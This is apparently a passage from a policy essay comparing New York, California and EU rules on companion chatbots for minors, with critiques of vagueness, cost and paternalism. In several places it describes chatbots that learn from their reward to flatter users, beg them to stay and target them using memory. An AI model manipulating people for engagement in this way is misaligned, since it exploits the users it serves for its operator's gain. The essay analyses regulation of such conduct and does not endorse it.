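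New York's law mentions optimisation once, in a ban on outputs that "optimize user engagement" in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. An operator with weak guardrails would therefore have less to comply with, and pursuing engagement within the guardrails remains lawful. The EU's ban on manipulation goes further because it covers manipulation that a system learned from its reward, but it applies only when significant harm is likely and doesn't require anyone to inspect the reward beforehand.

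Claude's constitution tells the model not to optimise for engagement, and the Model Spec tells OpenAI's models not to pursue revenue for the company. But these instructions don't bind the staff who choose which version of a model to release. A stronger commitment would cover that choice and let an outsider check the records.

Some limits on features indirectly weaken an operator's incentive to hold users' attention. If a child can use a chatbot for only two hours a day, the operator gains nothing from learning to keep that child for a third. Disabling notifications makes it harder to bring the child back, and removing memory makes targeting harder because the agent no longer has notes on each user. These measures seem more dependable than a ban on flattery, since a regulator can verify them without deciding what flattery is. They have drawbacks, as the peanut allergy example shows, and an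 operator can still make the permitted two hours as absorbing as possible.

The risk assessments and independent audits required by Adam's Law could eventually lead to scrutiny of rewards. Operators must assess a new or substantially modified chatbot before release, and the first audits are due by 2029. An auditor would learn much more about a chatbot's incentives by asking which measurements decided its last three releases than by asking only whether the parental controls were easy to find.

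### Vagueness, cost and paternalism

Critics of New York's law say that operators can't tell what it forbids. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, which raises the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Atkins (2026), in *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids*, reports that business groups consider the law unconstitutionally vague. The criticism is fair when it comes to flattery. If a boy writes a good opening sentence and the chatbot says so, the praise is accurate, but nothing in the text distinguishes it from flattery. The ban on personal opinions might also cover ordinary, useful feedback such as "I think your second paragraph is stronger".

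Supporters can reply that the attorney general's rules can clarify the terms, and that precise lists are easy to evade. Both replies have some force, but an operator facing $25,000 per violation may well stop praising children's work altogether while it waits for clarification. California's wording is better here. A tester can compare praise with its context to judge whether it is "disproportionate to the context", and because the law requires reasonable measures, not every misjudged compliment is a violation.

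Compliance costs include age checks, risk assessments, audits and legal advice. *Companion chatbots* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records industry objections that Adam's Law is too prescriptive and would burden startups. The law partly addresses this by exempting operators with under $500 million in yearly revenue from at least the duty to submit and publish audit summaries until 2032. That threshold is generous, since a small companion app can be as manipulative as a large one and may have fewer staff checking for manipulation. Age checks also burden adults, who have to prove their age. New York requires operators to offer at least one method that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and to delete the information immediately after the check.

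The paternalism objection is that these laws deprive young people of useful tools. The Business Council of New York State argued that the New York bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised a similar concern in 2025 when he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. He called the interactions it targeted abhorrent but wrote that the state couldn't prepare young people for AI by preventing them from using it. TechNet, an industry group, would rather lawmakers enforce existing laws and strengthen parental controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

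Campaigners reply that children are already bearing the risk. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) says that more than 300 mental health practitioners in New York endorsed the bill. Their endorsements show professional concern, but not how well the bill will work. Parental controls help only families who find and use them, and a parent who sees that a child is happy with a chatbot may have no reason to look. Paternalism is also easier to justify for a nine-year-old than for an adult or a seventeen-year-old, yet New York's law treats nine- and seventeen-year-olds the same way. California lets parents relax the default settings and makes some allowance for memory from the age of sixteen, which seems a more reasonable way to handle differences in age.

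The American laws protect adults much less than minors. Once a New Yorker has proved that she is eighteen, an AI companion may tell her that it loves her, flatter her and beg her to stay. Legislators may be right to allow this, since some adults want it and know what they are getting. But an adult can't make an informed choice about an agent that has learned from her reactions which plea works best on her, unless somebody tells her that it has.
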